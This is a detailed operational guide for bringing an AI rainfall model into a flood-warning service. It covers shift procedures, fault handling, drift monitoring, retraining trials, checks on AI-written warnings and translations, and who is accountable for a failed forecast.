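The standard operating procedure (SOP) has to specify in advance what the forecaster on duty should do when the AI model and the regional model disagree. If, at 17:20 on a Sunday, the AI model shows 130 mm of rain and the regional model shows 50 mm, the forecaster will have about half an hour to decide. The signed approval covers only what forecasters may use the Tavra model for.

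### A procedure for one shift

This SOP is for the evening shift, which runs from 16:30 to 04:30 and includes the 18:00 warning decision. The morning shift follows the same steps twelve hours later.

1. *16:30, take over.* Read the log and list the warnings in force. Check that nobody has suspended the AI model and that the version on the screen is the approved one, 1.0.
2. *16:45, look at the weather without the AI model.* Study the satellite images, gauges, radar, regional model and ECMWF forecast. By 17:20, write down a provisional decision for each district.
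3. *17:20, check the AI run.* It must have started from the 12:00 analysis and cover all three districts. If it is not complete by 17:30, follow the missing-run procedure. Do not open it if a tropical cyclone is approaching.
4. *17:30, compare.* An AI total above 114 mm is a signal of heavy rain, 106 to 114 mm is borderline, and anything lower is no signal. In the upper district, give no weight to a low total.
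5. *17:40, decide.* Use the table below.
6. *17:50, record.* Log both forecasts, the provisional and final decisions, and the reason for any change.
7. *18:00, issue.* Send the warning. Telephone the flood centre if it has not acknowledged the warning within ten minutes.
8. *After 18:00, keep watching.* Compare the gauges with the forecast every hour in any district that has a warning or a borderline total.
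9. *04:15, hand over.* Go through the warnings, faults and unresolved disagreements with the next forecaster, who repeats them back and signs the log.

| AI model | Existing guidance | What the forecaster does |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Heavy rain | Issues a warning |
| Signal | No heavy rain | Issues a warning, unless observations clearly contradict the AI model and a senior colleague agrees to reject it |
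| Borderline | No heavy rain | Issues a warning if the observations show more rain developing than the existing guidance predicted; otherwise looks again at 20:00 |
| Borderline or no signal | Heavy rain | Decides from the existing guidance and observations, as before the AI model arrived |
| No signal | No heavy rain | Issues no warning unless the observations give a reason to |

A useful log entry is short and specific: "Upper district. AI 130 mm, regional model 50 mm. Storms growing upstream on satellite since 16:00. Changed from no warning to warning." A colleague can check that reason against the satellite archive the next day, which isn't possible if the entry is only "Forecaster's judgement".

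### Missing runs, strange output and intruders

| | Missing run | Implausible output | Suspected security breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No complete run at 17:30 or 05:30 | A value that cannot be right, such as negative rainfall | An unknown login, an altered model file, or a warning that nobody on shift wrote |
| Owner | Duty forecaster | Duty forecaster | On-call engineer |
| First action | Decide without the AI model and call the engineer | Hide the run and call the engineer | Disconnect the AI computer from the network but leave it switched on |
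| Time limit | Warning decision on time; engineer responds within 15 minutes | Run hidden within 5 minutes; new run within 30 | Disconnected within 10 minutes; head of forecasting and security officer told within 30 |
| Return to use | The next complete run | A clean run and a known cause | Both officials sign |

When a run is missing, the service does not reuse the previous one, because the Tavra model caught far fewer storms when it started from an old analysis. The National Hurricane Center, however, reuses earlier runs every day. Its conventional global model finishes about an hour after the official forecast goes out, so software takes the previous run and shifts it to match the storm's observed position and strength, according to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). The center accepts runs up to 12 hours old. Rainfall over a basin is harder to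 shift than a storm track, which is the path of a single point.

Forecasters also need to distinguish impossible output from surprising output. A run that fails the consistency checks contains an impossible value, so it should be removed from the screen. A total above the basin's record may be a fault or a correct forecast of an extreme event. The forecaster should take it seriously while the engineer repeats the run on the backup computer.

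Staff who suspect a breach should communicate by telephone, because an intruder may be able to read their email. They should leave the affected computer on, because switching it off erases evidence held in its memory. If a false warning has already gone out, the duty forecaster corrects it through the flood centre before anyone starts investigating. Software can detect an altered model file by comparing its checksum with that of the approved copy. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes.

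### How forecasters judge AI guidance

A procedure works only if forecasters rely on the model about as much as its performance justifies. *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed research on their attitudes. The researchers interviewed 29 US forecasters between October 2021 and July 2023, 16 about severe storms and 13 about coastal fog. They selected offices at random from areas with those hazards and showed each forecaster a prototype AI tool. They told 17 forecasters from the start that it was AI, but described it to the other 12 only as "new guidance" until the end.

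None of the 29 opposed using AI in forecasting, and none of the 12 thought less of the tool after learning what it was. Many cared mainly about how well its output matched what happened. But offices could decline to take part, and Wirz and colleagues acknowledge that sceptics may have stayed away or kept quiet. Forecasters' worries included rare events missing from the training data, opaque models and losing their jobs.

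*Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (Cains, Wirz and colleagues, 2024) looks more closely at the 16 severe-storm interviews, so the two papers share much of their evidence. After a short introduction to the tool, forecasters rated its trustworthiness from 2 to 8 out of 10, and three declined to rate it because they knew too little. The forecasters then read more about the tool while thinking aloud. Verification results raised trust for 14 of the 16, and information about the developers raised it for 11. In a survey before the interviews, at least half considered it essential to know how guidance fails and to be able to compare it with observations, both in training and on shift.

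*Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts* (McGovern, 2025) describes trust as developing over time in three overlapping phases: a first look, a closer examination away from live forecasting, and experience in real time. Forecasters who first see a model on the day it enters service miss two of these phases.

These studies recorded opinions about prototypes, so they can't show how forecasters use an approved model on a busy night. Some interviewees reasonably feared that colleagues would come to trust an AI tool and then apply it to weather outside its training data, but neither study measured over-reliance.

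In spring 2024, participants at a US testbed for severe weather compared seven-day forecasts from three AI models with those from GFS, NOAA's conventional global model. They rated GFS best on 11 of 20 days and GraphCast, the best-rated AI model, on four. GFS came out ahead less often on objective scores than in these ratings, and McGovern suggests that people preferred its more realistic detail. AI models have improved a great deal since then, but people can still find a sharp map more convincing than a blurred one with smaller errors.

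An agency can use the Tavra log to count cases of over-reliance, where a forecaster changes a correct provisional decision to a wrong one after opening the AI run, and under-reliance, where the forecaster keeps a wrong decision even though the AI model was right. With eight heavy-rain days a year, there will be few such cases, so trainers should also insert false AI forecasts into replayed storms and count how many forecasters accept them.

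### Whether forecasters' changes help

Hurricane forecasts provide the best recent evidence because the National Hurricane Center scores its official forecasts every year against the model forecasts it uses as guidance. In 2025, the first season it used the new AI models in real time, its official Atlantic track forecasts beat the usual automatic blends of models. But the average of Google DeepMind's ensemble was slightly more accurate than the official forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's model beat the official track forecasts from 48 to 120 hours ahead.

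After forecasters had a season's experience with DeepMind's model, its track errors were still smaller than the official forecast's. The Miami television station Local 10 reported in *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that this was true across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific through 6 September 2026.

Forecasters did better on intensity. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official intensity forecast beat every model at 12 and 96 hours and roughly matched DeepMind's at other times. From 2023 to 2025, forecasters were also better than the real-time guidance in both oceans at predicting rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. Their track forecasts were also more consistent from one to the next. It matters that forecasters know what each model does well and badly. ECMWF's AI model also beat the official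 track forecasts in 2025 but had almost no skill on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

*Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity* (2026) reports that official forecasts of wind speed 24 hours ahead had an average error of 7.68 knots, while conventional guidance models had errors of 8.85 to 11.06 knots. The models did not all cover the same storms, but each was scored on the same cases as one neural model. The official forecast beat the neural model by 1.34 knots, while no guidance model beat the neural model by more than 0.05 knots.

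People add less to routine forecasts. A poster from the American Meteorological Society (2016) reported that an automatic blend of models already scored about as well at weather stations as the forecasts that US forecasters edited by hand. *Towards a Future Forecast Process* (Ramsdale), a conference abstract from Britain's Met Office, proposes that software highlight hazards so that meteorologists can concentrate on them instead of on routine products.

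The evidence supports this division of work, though none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the forecaster's changes. The official hurricane forecast, for example, already uses the models it is compared with. Agencies could measure the effect of those changes more directly by saving the model guidance before anyone edits it, then scoring both versions.

The test should count costs as well as correct decisions. Suppose Tavra forecasters reject 12 AI signals in a season, and heavy rain follows only one of them. They are right 92% of the time, and the 11 correct rejections save $1.1 million in unnecessary warnings, at $100,000 each. But the missed event costs $2 million, which is $1.9 million more than a warning would have cost. The rejections therefore lose $800,000 overall. At these costs, forecasters have to be right at least 19 times for every mistake to break even, so the SOP requires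 a second person to agree before anyone rejects a signal.

### Training and competence records

WMO's *Numerical Weather Prediction Skills and Knowledge for Operational Meteorologists* lists five skills for interpreting forecast models. It covers physics-based models and does not mention AI, but the list needs only a few additions to cover AI models.

| WMO skill | Addition for the Tavra model |
|---|---|
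| Access and integrate the required data | Check the version, the analysis time and whether the run is complete |
| Assess recent performance from verification scores | Read the monitoring charts, and know how little eight storms can prove |
| Analyse observations and apply conceptual models | Make a provisional decision before opening the AI run |
| Determine confidence in the output | Recall the written limits, and treat agreement between related AI models as weak evidence |
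| Determine possible outcomes | Allow for much more rain than the model shows in the largest storms |

Forecasters' training also has to explain that developers usually train an AI model once and retrain it only occasionally. Several of the forecasters that Wirz and colleagues interviewed expected AI guidance to keep learning from its own mistakes. A forecaster who expects the model to correct itself may not report a fault.

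One forecaster told Cains and colleagues that explanations of how a model works belong in training before the season, not on the day of a severe storm. For the Tavra, that training could consist of one classroom day followed by five replayed shifts that include a missing run and a planted false forecast. The Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts* mentions staff taking data science courses. These would suit the engineers and verification specialists better than everyone on shift.

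WMO's document leaves record-keeping to each organisation. A competence record can be one line per person: name, model version, training date, replay results, assessor and expiry date. It should expire after a year, or sooner if the service installs a version that behaves differently. A forecaster whose record has lapsed can still work the shift but makes decisions without the AI model, which gives managers a reason to keep the records current.

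### Monitoring the model in service

Counting missed storms is too slow for detecting that a model has got worse. The eight heavy-rain events in a season are too few to judge the model by, as they were in the trial, so the service would wait a year and get only weak evidence.

Ordinary days provide evidence sooner. The service can calculate a rolling ratio from every gauge in the basin:

R = AI model's mean error over the last 30 days ÷ existing guidance's mean error over the same days

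Dividing a model's errors by those of the existing guidance accounts for difficult weather, which can otherwise make good forecasts look poor. In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, official intensity forecasts were close to their best ever when measured against a simple statistical reference, even though their errors from 60 to 120 hours ahead were 40–50% larger than the five-year average. The reference's errors had risen by up to 90% because so many storms strengthened rapidly.

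The ratio can mislead when the existing guidance changes. If an upgrade improves the physics-based model, R rises even though the AI model is no worse. The service should therefore plot both errors separately and compare each with climatology, a baseline that model upgrades don't change.

The hindcasts serve as the approved baseline. To set alarm levels, engineers calculate R for every 30-day window in them. They set the yellow level at the value that R exceeded in 5% of windows and the red level at the value it exceeded in 1%. A 200-day season has nearly seven separate windows, so even a sound model would set off a yellow alarm in at least one of them fairly often:

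1 − 0.95^(200/30) ≈ 29%

The figure for the red level is about 6%. Checking a rolling score every day raises both figures. A yellow alarm should therefore start an investigation, not a suspension.

| Level | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | R passes the 5% level, or the input data move outside the range seen in testing | The engineer looks for a cause within three working days, and forecasters see a notice |
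| Red | R passes the 1% level | The head of forecasting decides before the next warning decision whether to suspend the model |
| Withdrawal | A condition for withdrawal in the concept of operations occurs | The head of forecasting suspends the model immediately |

Engineers can detect some problems without waiting to see whether the forecast rain falls. Each day, software can compare the average and spread of every input variable with those in the test data. It can also track how much the AI forecasts usually differ from physics-based ones, since a sudden change means one of the two systems has changed.

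Stopping the model should be easier than restarting it. The duty forecaster may ignore it for one shift without asking anyone, and the engineer may disconnect it for a technical or security fault. Only the head of forecasting, or a named deputy, may extend or end a suspension. While the model is suspended, it can't help forecasters spot storms that the existing guidance misses. Every suspension therefore needs a review date within five working days, so that a precaution taken in October doesn't last until the following summer.

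### How Google Flu Trends drifted

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008 to estimate flu activity from web searches, is the best-known case of a forecast that went wrong in use. Its developers compared 50 million common search queries with data from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and chose the 45 that together fitted best. Ginsberg and colleagues reported in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009) that the estimates correlated closely with the official figures and were available one to two weeks earlier.

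Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Google revised the system, but its estimates then drifted too high. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that they were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In the 2012–13 season, the system estimated more than double the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the CDC reported. A projection from the CDC's own three-week-old figures would have been more accurate. Google stopped publishing new estimates in 2015.

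Lazer and colleagues suspected that changes to Google's search engine were partly to blame. If the search engine starts suggesting flu-related searches, more people make them, even if no more people are ill. The engineers who improved the search engine had no reason to think about flu estimates, and the flu model still received the same kind of data in the same format.

A simple count of consecutive overestimates would have revealed the drift. The estimates were too high in all but eight of the 108 weeks, so there must have been at least 12 overestimates in a row. If high and low errors were equally likely and independent, the chance of 12 in a row from a given start would be about 1 in 4,000. Flu errors persist from week to week, so the true probability is higher, but an alarm after eight consecutive overestimates would still have been worth investigating. The comparison with old CDC figures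 would have been even more useful, because it would have shown that users had a better forecast available for free.

But when Lazer and colleagues combined the search data with the delayed CDC figures, the error was about half that of Flu Trends alone. Regular recalibration might have kept the system usable.

### When the supplier changes the analysis

AI weather models can drift in much the same way when the organisation that supplies the analysis improves it for its own reasons. When ECMWF upgraded its physics-based system in May 2026, several AI models that started from the new analysis became less accurate. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that errors in AIFS version 1's near-ground temperature forecasts rose by up to 20%.

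A new analysis can contain different patterns from the old one even when the variables, units and grid are the same and every value is plausible. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), a paper on ECMWF's AI model for forecasts several weeks ahead, describes large differences between two ECMWF datasets. ECMWF made the ERA5 reanalysis with an old version of its system on a grid of about 31 km and took sea temperatures from an outside source. Its current analysis uses a grid of about 9 km and updates the ocean and sea ice together with the atmosphere. A model trained on one dataset therefore receives unfamiliar patterns when it runs on the other. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) explains that small mismatches can then grow as the model uses its own output as input for the next step.

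When a supplier upgrades its system, the data it sends can change in ways that range checks will not detect. A checksum on the model file will not detect the change either, because the model is still the same. An agency has to read its supplier's upgrade notices and test the new data before using it.

The usual remedy is to train the model further on recent analyses. In *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026), a system that steers ECMWF's physics-based model with AIFS performed up to 10% better when AIFS was fine-tuned on data up to 2023 instead of 2020. The researchers could not separate the effect of newer data from that of more data.

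ECMWF had only about five months of prototype data from its new system, mostly from summer. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, tried two ways of training on it. When they used the prototype data alone in a final training step, the model either fitted those few months too closely or learned too little from them. Mixing the prototype data with older operational data worked better. Even so, near-surface Arctic temperature errors were 30% larger in version 2 than in version 1.1 when the team scored each version against its own analysis. The loss of accuracy was less evident when they scored the versions against observations.

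Retraining can also make a model worse. *CSU-PCAST* (2025) reports that fine-tuning its AI rainfall model on the NOAA analyses it would receive in daily use left light-rain forecasts about the same but made forecasts of 10–20 mm worse. The paper suggests that the model may have absorbed errors from the analyses. A flood service would have been better off without the retraining, so a retrained model needs to be tested as a new version.

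### Which changes need a new trial

| Change | Test before use |
|---|---|
| Screen layout or wording, with no change to the numbers | A colleague checks it |
| Software library, operating system or computer | Rerun 20 past storms and compare the totals |
| Warning threshold | Recount hits, misses and false alarms on seasons not used to choose it |
| Supplier's analysis | Short trial: run the model from the old and new analyses side by side for at least 30 days |
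| Retrained model of the same design | New hindcasts and stress tests, then a short trial |
| New design, hazard, region or lead time, or more automation | Full trial through a rainy season |

The head of forecasting signs off on every change except the first. If a short trial shows that a change would have altered a real warning, the service runs a full trial. A side-by-side trial takes less time than a first approval because both runs cover the same weather. If the two totals differ by no more than 4 mm, the difference already seen between repeated runs, the new analysis is unlikely to affect many warnings. But a trial in a dry month provides little evidence about storms, so the service should also ask the supplier for test data from a wet period.

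The service doesn't have to install every new version of a model. If developers object that a full trial takes longer than a version stays current, the service could skip two versions and test the third, as long as the one in use still meets its baseline.

The supplier, however, sets the date of a change to the analysis. For the May 2026 upgrade, ECMWF planned to start the last test phase of the physics-based system on 19 February, nearly 12 weeks before the launch. The equivalent phase for the AI models began in late March and lasted about one working month. ECMWF warned that the changes could "critically impact" users' processing chains and told users to repeat their data tests if their requirements changed. A small service that reads such notices a month late has almost no time left for a trial.

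The US National Weather Service gives users more notice of larger changes. It gave five weeks' notice of one upgrade to its automatic blend of models (Manikin, 2025, *Upgrade of National Blend of Models guidance effective May 20, 2025*). It invited comments on the next version, a larger change, in July 2025, and that version went live on 5 May 2026 (NOAA, 2026, *National Blend of Models (NBM) Upgraded to Version 5.0*).

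The smaller upgrade was also delayed. On 19 May, the day before it was due, the service postponed it by a week because of a Critical Weather Day, according to the revised notice, Manikin's *Upgrade of National Blend of Models guidance effective May 27, 2025*. The Tavra service should adopt a similar rule and install no updates while a heavy-rain warning is in force or likely within two days.

### Returning to the old version

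1. Before the upgrade, engineers save the old model, its software container, settings and checksum, and practise restoring them.
2. For the first 30 days, the old version keeps running in the background, and engineers compare the two each day.
3. The on-call engineer switches back if the new version fails twice in a row, triggers a red alarm or produces impossible values. The duty forecaster can also request it.
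4. The switch takes no more than 15 minutes. The engineer then checks the version number on the forecasters' screens and records the change.
5. The head of forecasting decides within five working days whether to repair the new version or keep the old one.

Going back to the old version works only while it still has the input it was tested with. ECMWF launched version 2 of its AIFS ensemble on the same day as its new analysis because version 1 performed worse with that analysis, which also made version 1 a poor fallback. After a change to the analysis, the Tavra service should therefore switch off the AI model if the new version fails, unless it has also tested the old version with the new data. The forecaster then completes steps 1, 2 and 6 to 9 of the SOP as usual and issues the provisional decision.

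## Checking AI-written text, translations and maps

After the Tavra forecaster decides to issue a warning, someone has to write it, and often translate it and draw a map. Software that does these jobs can introduce errors even when the forecast is correct. For example, the forecaster may expect 130 mm of rain in the upper district tonight, but the public may read a fluent warning about the lower district tomorrow. The error would not change the hit rate, which only compares rainfall forecasts with rain gauge readings.

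After Hurricane Isaias in October 2026, a local emergency manager asked a chatbot for a graphic showing where a "sting jet", a narrow band of very strong wind, might threaten the Alabama coast, and published the result. Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, reported that the graphic was inaccurate. Most emergency management agencies forbid staff to use generative AI, but experts told Bittle that its use is probably widespread anyway. An agency that relies only on a ban may therefore end up with unchecked AI text.

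### Why fluent text needs its own tests

*SynopticBench* (Higgins, Mamalakis and Agarwal, 2026) tested vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. It paired about 1.37 million forecast discussions by US forecasters with maps from NOAA's conventional global model. The AI models had to describe the weather near a marked place on each map.

Common text scores measure how closely the wording resembles a human version, and here they gave contradictory results. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came last on three of the four similarity scores but first when another AI model graded the texts. The AI grader was not reliable either, since it gave a Llama model the same score, 0.26 out of 1, with and without the map.

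The UVA Environmental Institute's *Can AI Explain the Weather?* (2026) reports a case in which an AI model described a trough (low pressure) over the south-eastern United States where the forecast had a ridge (high pressure). The text did not score clearly lower on the usual metrics, but it scored zero on SPACE, the research team's own metric.

SPACE picks out each pressure system and its location from both texts. It then multiplies the share of all systems that have a match by how well the balance of highs and lows agrees among the matched systems. Invented and omitted systems both lower the share that match. Across the whole country, Gemini scored 0.67, slightly less than the 0.68 for old discussions picked at random from the same place and month. For single locations, the best model scored 0.26 and the old discussions 0.20.

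Most of the models were small, and the test covered pressure systems rather than warnings, so these figures don't show how well a current model would write a flood warning. An agency can still use the method by listing the facts that matter in a warning and scoring the text on those instead of its style.

### The Met Office's text trials

Britain's Met Office tested the use of AI to write the Shipping Forecast, which covers the next 24 hours in 31 sea areas and uses a strict vocabulary. *The promising potential of vision language models* (Steele, Dale and colleagues, 2025) compares two methods. A language model worked from a written summary of the forecast data, while a vision-language model worked from one- or two-second videos of the data. The team counted how many words exactly matched the forecasters' text.

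| Element | Language model | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Sea state | 75% | 59% |
| Visibility | 75% | 64% |
| Weather | 42% | 44% |
| Wind | 57% | 40% |
| Average | 62% | 52% |

These scores combine precision (the share of the model's words that were right) and recall (the share of the forecasters' words that the model produced). For sea state, the vision-language model had a precision of 89% but a recall of only 44%, so it left out more than half of the forecasters' words. A sailor could easily overlook such omissions.

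Steele and colleagues rejected a score that accepts similar words because it made the results look too good. But exact matching penalizes leaving out a gale no more than leaving out any other word, and it counts a correct forecast in different words as wrong. The roughly 1,500 examples also came from a single winter, and the team split them at random between training and testing, which may have inflated the vision-language model's scores.

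The trial lasted six weeks, and none of its output went into the public forecast. The Met Office has no current plans to use AI to produce the Shipping Forecast operationally, though it hopes such tools could draft some of its nearly 300 text products.

A separate prototype is closer to practical use. It writes a complete first draft directly from model data, whereas forecasters now start by editing the previous forecast, which is six hours old. The Met Office's *Smarter forecasts, safer seas* reports that the prototype's text was as accurate as the forecasters' own in trials, but gives no figures. The article mentions AI as a possible later addition, so the prototype probably relies mainly on fixed rules.

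The Met Office already has a better test than word matching. It converts the issued text back into a forecast for each sea area and compares that forecast with observations and model analyses. By this measure, the wind speed forecasts were right 72% of the time in 2014 and 82% in 2024. An agency could score AI drafts the same way, so that harmless differences in wording would not count as errors.

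### Invented towns in Idaho

On 3 January 2026, the National Weather Service office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast map for Camas Prairie, Idaho, that included two towns that do not exist. The map showed a 10% chance of high winds at "Orangeotild" and weaker gusts at "Whata Bod". The agency confirmed that the office had used AI to create the base map, the background showing places beneath the forecast, according to Mellen, in *‘Whata Bod’*.

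The office deleted the post on Monday, the day the Washington Post asked about it. The agency called the deletion a quick correction, but the map had been public for about two days. Gizmodo thought the replacement also looked AI-generated, though with fewer errors. In November 2025, the Rapid City office had posted a forecast image with misspelled place names and Google's Gemini logo. The agency did not confirm whether AI had made that image.

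The agency does not prohibit AI in public material but does not use it often. John Sokich, who worked there for 45 years, told Mellen that its policy is to label experimental products and that the missing label was probably an oversight. A label would not have made the map usable. Image generators draw lettering as part of the picture instead of looking up each town in a database, so they are the wrong tool for a base map.

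### The US translation project

An estimated 26 million people in the United States have limited ability to understand English. Volunteer teams of bilingual forecasters began translating National Weather Service products in 2014, on top of their normal work. In early 2021 the agency started a project to translate them with AI. It first tested a Google tool and then chose LILT, a translation company.

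*From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) describes a nine-month pilot in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Forecasters corrected AI drafts of hurricane products, and the model learned from each correction. In 2023, translating a public hurricane advisory took five to seven minutes, down from 45 minutes to an hour by hand.

The model's score for predicting the reviewers' words rose from an estimated 65% to 99%. Trujillo-Falcón cited accuracy above 95% in the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Researchers advance first-of-its-kind AI tool for translating life-saving weather warnings*. But LILT calculates the prediction score only for translations that people edit, so it does not cover the fully automatic ones on the agency's public website.

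The website opened in October 2023. By December 2025, the National Hurricane Center and about a quarter of local forecast offices were taking part, with translations into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan, according to *Weather Safety* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. MeriTalk put the number of participating local offices at 36. The hurricane center made its AI translations into Spanish official from the 2025 season.

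The agency does not use AI translations in Wireless Emergency Alerts, the messages sent directly to mobile phones. It sends all its own phone alerts in English and Spanish, but the Spanish ones use fixed templates. GAO, quoted in Nextgov's *National Weather Service’s AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026), explained that wireless carriers support only certain characters, so the agency worked with two other federal agencies on templates that avoid the rest.

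The project's contract with LILT expired in March 2025, and translations stopped for about three weeks. MeriTalk attributed the delay to a new rule requiring the Commerce Department to review every NOAA contract above $100,000. The revised contract cut annual funding from about $1 million to $600,000 and ruled out work on new languages before April 2026. The agency requested no funds for the project for 2026 while it waited for guidance on an order making English the official language.

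On 26 January 2026, GAO reported that the project had no measurable goals, no statement of the resources it needed and no updated long-term plan. Agency officials said they did not yet know how the project would fit into other work, such as a redesign of the main website, and that Congress had not required a new plan. GAO recommended a plan that sets dated goals, the staff and money each one needs, and ways to deal with obstacles. NOAA agreed and promised to include one in a wider language access plan. GAO still listed the recommendation as open in April.

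The project has continued to grow. *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2026) reports warnings from 31 offices in up to 12 languages, and translated safety material for the football World Cup. The paper counts fewer offices than MeriTalk does and does not explain the difference. The National Weather Service's *NWS Product Translations* page still describes the website as experimental, almost three years after its launch and well past the agency's usual one-year limit.

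GAO criticised the planning and did not measure how often the translations were wrong. An agency copying the project should therefore use the same training methods, but set a maximum rate of serious errors from the start and secure funding that continues after a contract ends.

### Six checks before and after publication

Suppose the Tavra service wants AI to write its warnings and translate them into a second local language. It could use these checks:

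1. *Generate text only from structured data.* The language model receives a short record with the hazard, district, rainfall, start, end and recommended action. It has no access to the web or to old warnings. Mapping software draws the towns and borders from an official database.
2. *Compare every fact automatically.* Separate software extracts each number, time, place and severity term from the text and checks it against the record. It also checks that nothing in the record is missing from the text. A list of official place names would have stopped the Idaho map.
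3. *Use an approved glossary.* The service fixes the translation of each warning term and recommended action, and the software rejects any other.
4. *Have bilingual reviewers score errors by consequence.* They read a test set before launch and a sample every month afterwards.
5. *Label AI content.* The label appears beside the text or inside the image, where it survives sharing.
6. *Correct mistakes publicly.* The service sends the correction through every channel and in every language it used for the original, and states what was wrong.

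The automatic comparison catches wrong facts but can miss a wrong meaning. For example, "The upper district does not need to evacuate before 18:00" contains the right place and time but could reverse the advice. The software can require the approved sentence for each action, and a person should read any other wording.

Glossaries matter because even a correct word can be unfamiliar to some readers or fail to convey a warning. San Juan's forecasters had long used "tronada" for a thunderstorm, but Cuban and Mexican colleagues did not recognise it, so the national model uses "tormenta eléctrica". In 1987 a tornado hit Saragosa, Texas, where many residents spoke only Spanish. The local Spanish-language station had broadcast the warning, but the literal translation failed because "warning" had no direct Spanish equivalent, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign.

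The National Weather Service also checks translations by having a second AI model turn them back into English and scoring the result against the original. This helps staff who do not speak the language, but the scores can be misleading. In one example, the Spanish translation of "Tropical Weather Outlook" was identical to the human version, while the French one changed "outlook" to "forecast", yet the French version did better on four of the five scores. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues note that short phrases distort some of these measures. Back-translation would probably also miss "tronada", since it comes back as "thunderstorm". The method is best for choosing which translations a person should read first.

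#### Scoring errors by consequence

| Error in a translated warning | Class | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong district, or no instruction to leave the flood plain | Critical | Stop automatic publication and correct at once |
| A storm term that some readers do not know | Serious | Correct the text and the glossary the same day |
| Awkward grammar with a clear meaning | Minor | Fix in the next update |

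An agency that compares translation systems only by counting errors could choose the wrong one. A system that names the wrong district twice in 100 warnings makes far fewer errors than one that makes 40 grammar mistakes, but it is much more dangerous.

To show that the critical-error rate is below 1%, reviewers would need to check about 300 varied warnings and find no such error, according to the rule of three, so they would have to include old and invented warnings. At five minutes per warning, this would take 25 hours for each language.

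#### Labels and corrections

China requires providers by law to label AI output, but practice varies between US agencies. The Defense Department tells its components to approve AI output before releasing it and to disclose AI use in public affairs images, according to ExecutiveGov.

The National Weather Service puts a notice on its translations saying that they may contain errors and omissions and that the English text is always the authorised version. The notice is honest, but people who need the translation usually can't check the English. They are unlikely to notice an omission, since the remaining text may read well. The notice would be more useful if it included a telephone number for reaching staff who speak the language.

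Readers can also give each translation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and negative ratings go to human reviewers. The ratings do not identify the mistake, and a reader who has never seen the original may approve a translation that is fluent but wrong.

Social media platforms can introduce errors when they automatically translate an agency's accurate posts. During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, Facebook automatically translated a correct Spanish post by the hurricane center into English and turned "storm surge" into "cyclonic dizziness". An agency should therefore check its posts as the public sees them and publish its own version in each main language. For other faults, staff can follow the service's general procedures and keep the AI writer switched off until engineers find the cause.

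### Templates, reviewed drafts and unreviewed text

Gordon (2024) traces agencies' use of computers to write forecasts back to 1970, decades before language models. Most warnings contain the same few kinds of facts, so a template with blanks for the place, time and amount is often enough.

| Method | Time to publish | Main risk | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | Seconds | It cannot describe an unusual situation, and one mistake repeats every time | Urgent warnings |
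| AI draft with human review | Two to seven minutes for San Juan's hurricane products in 2023 | A tired reviewer misses an error, or nobody is available at night | Advisories and longer forecasts |
| Unreviewed AI text | About a minute for a US translation | A wrong or missing fact reaches the public | Routine forecasts, or warnings with no approved template |

Templates are the safest choice for the core of a warning because reviewers can check them before the emergency. Ten hazards in five languages need only 50 templates. From 2028, US regulators will require wireless carriers to support phone alert templates in English and 14 other languages.

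But withholding imperfect translations also harms people. GAO warned that those who can't understand a warning face greater danger and that confusion can slow the emergency response. The Office of U.S. Rep. Barragán (2025) wrote in a letter that local staff had to do their own translations during the 2025 lapse, and that many communities would probably stop sending multilingual alerts if central support failed again. Text written by people also has flaws. Bittle reported that emergency managers often use jargon and leave out information the public needs.

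Suppose 2% of unreviewed translations were seriously misleading. Publishing nothing would be better only if each misleading translation did more than 49 times as much harm as a correct one does good. The 2% is invented, and errors might be more common in warnings about rare, severe events, where they matter most. However, people who get no official translation may use a general-purpose tool like the one that produced "cyclonic dizziness", so an agency that waits for perfect text may leave them with a worse translation.

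For the Tavra, the service could send a template message with the district, time and recommended action as soon as the forecaster decides. A labelled AI translation of the details could follow a minute later if it passed the automatic checks, and a bilingual colleague could read it within the next ten minutes. If the translation failed, the service would still have told people when to leave through the template message.

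## Assigning responsibility for failed forecasts

The template message goes out only if a forecaster decides to warn. Suppose nobody on the evening shift expects heavy rain, and by morning the Tavra has flooded the upper district. People will ask who was responsible, and they may mean any of four things:

- who did the task that went wrong
- who approved the system and the way staff use it
- who has to explain the failure in public
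- who pays for the harm.

Responsibility for a failed forecast is often divided among several people. For example, a duty forecaster may decide at 18:00 not to issue a warning, using a model and procedure that the head of forecasting approved. The agency head should answer journalists' questions, because a forecaster can't answer for the budget or staffing. National law determines who pays compensation, regardless of what the agency writes in its own documents.

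### Naming an owner before launch

An agency should decide who is responsible for failed forecasts before it uses a model, as *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends. The survey proposes a matrix that assigns an owner to each job, from model design and data to approval, daily operation and incident response. The matrix also covers independent audit and redress for users, which are easy to overlook because forecasters don't need them during a shift.

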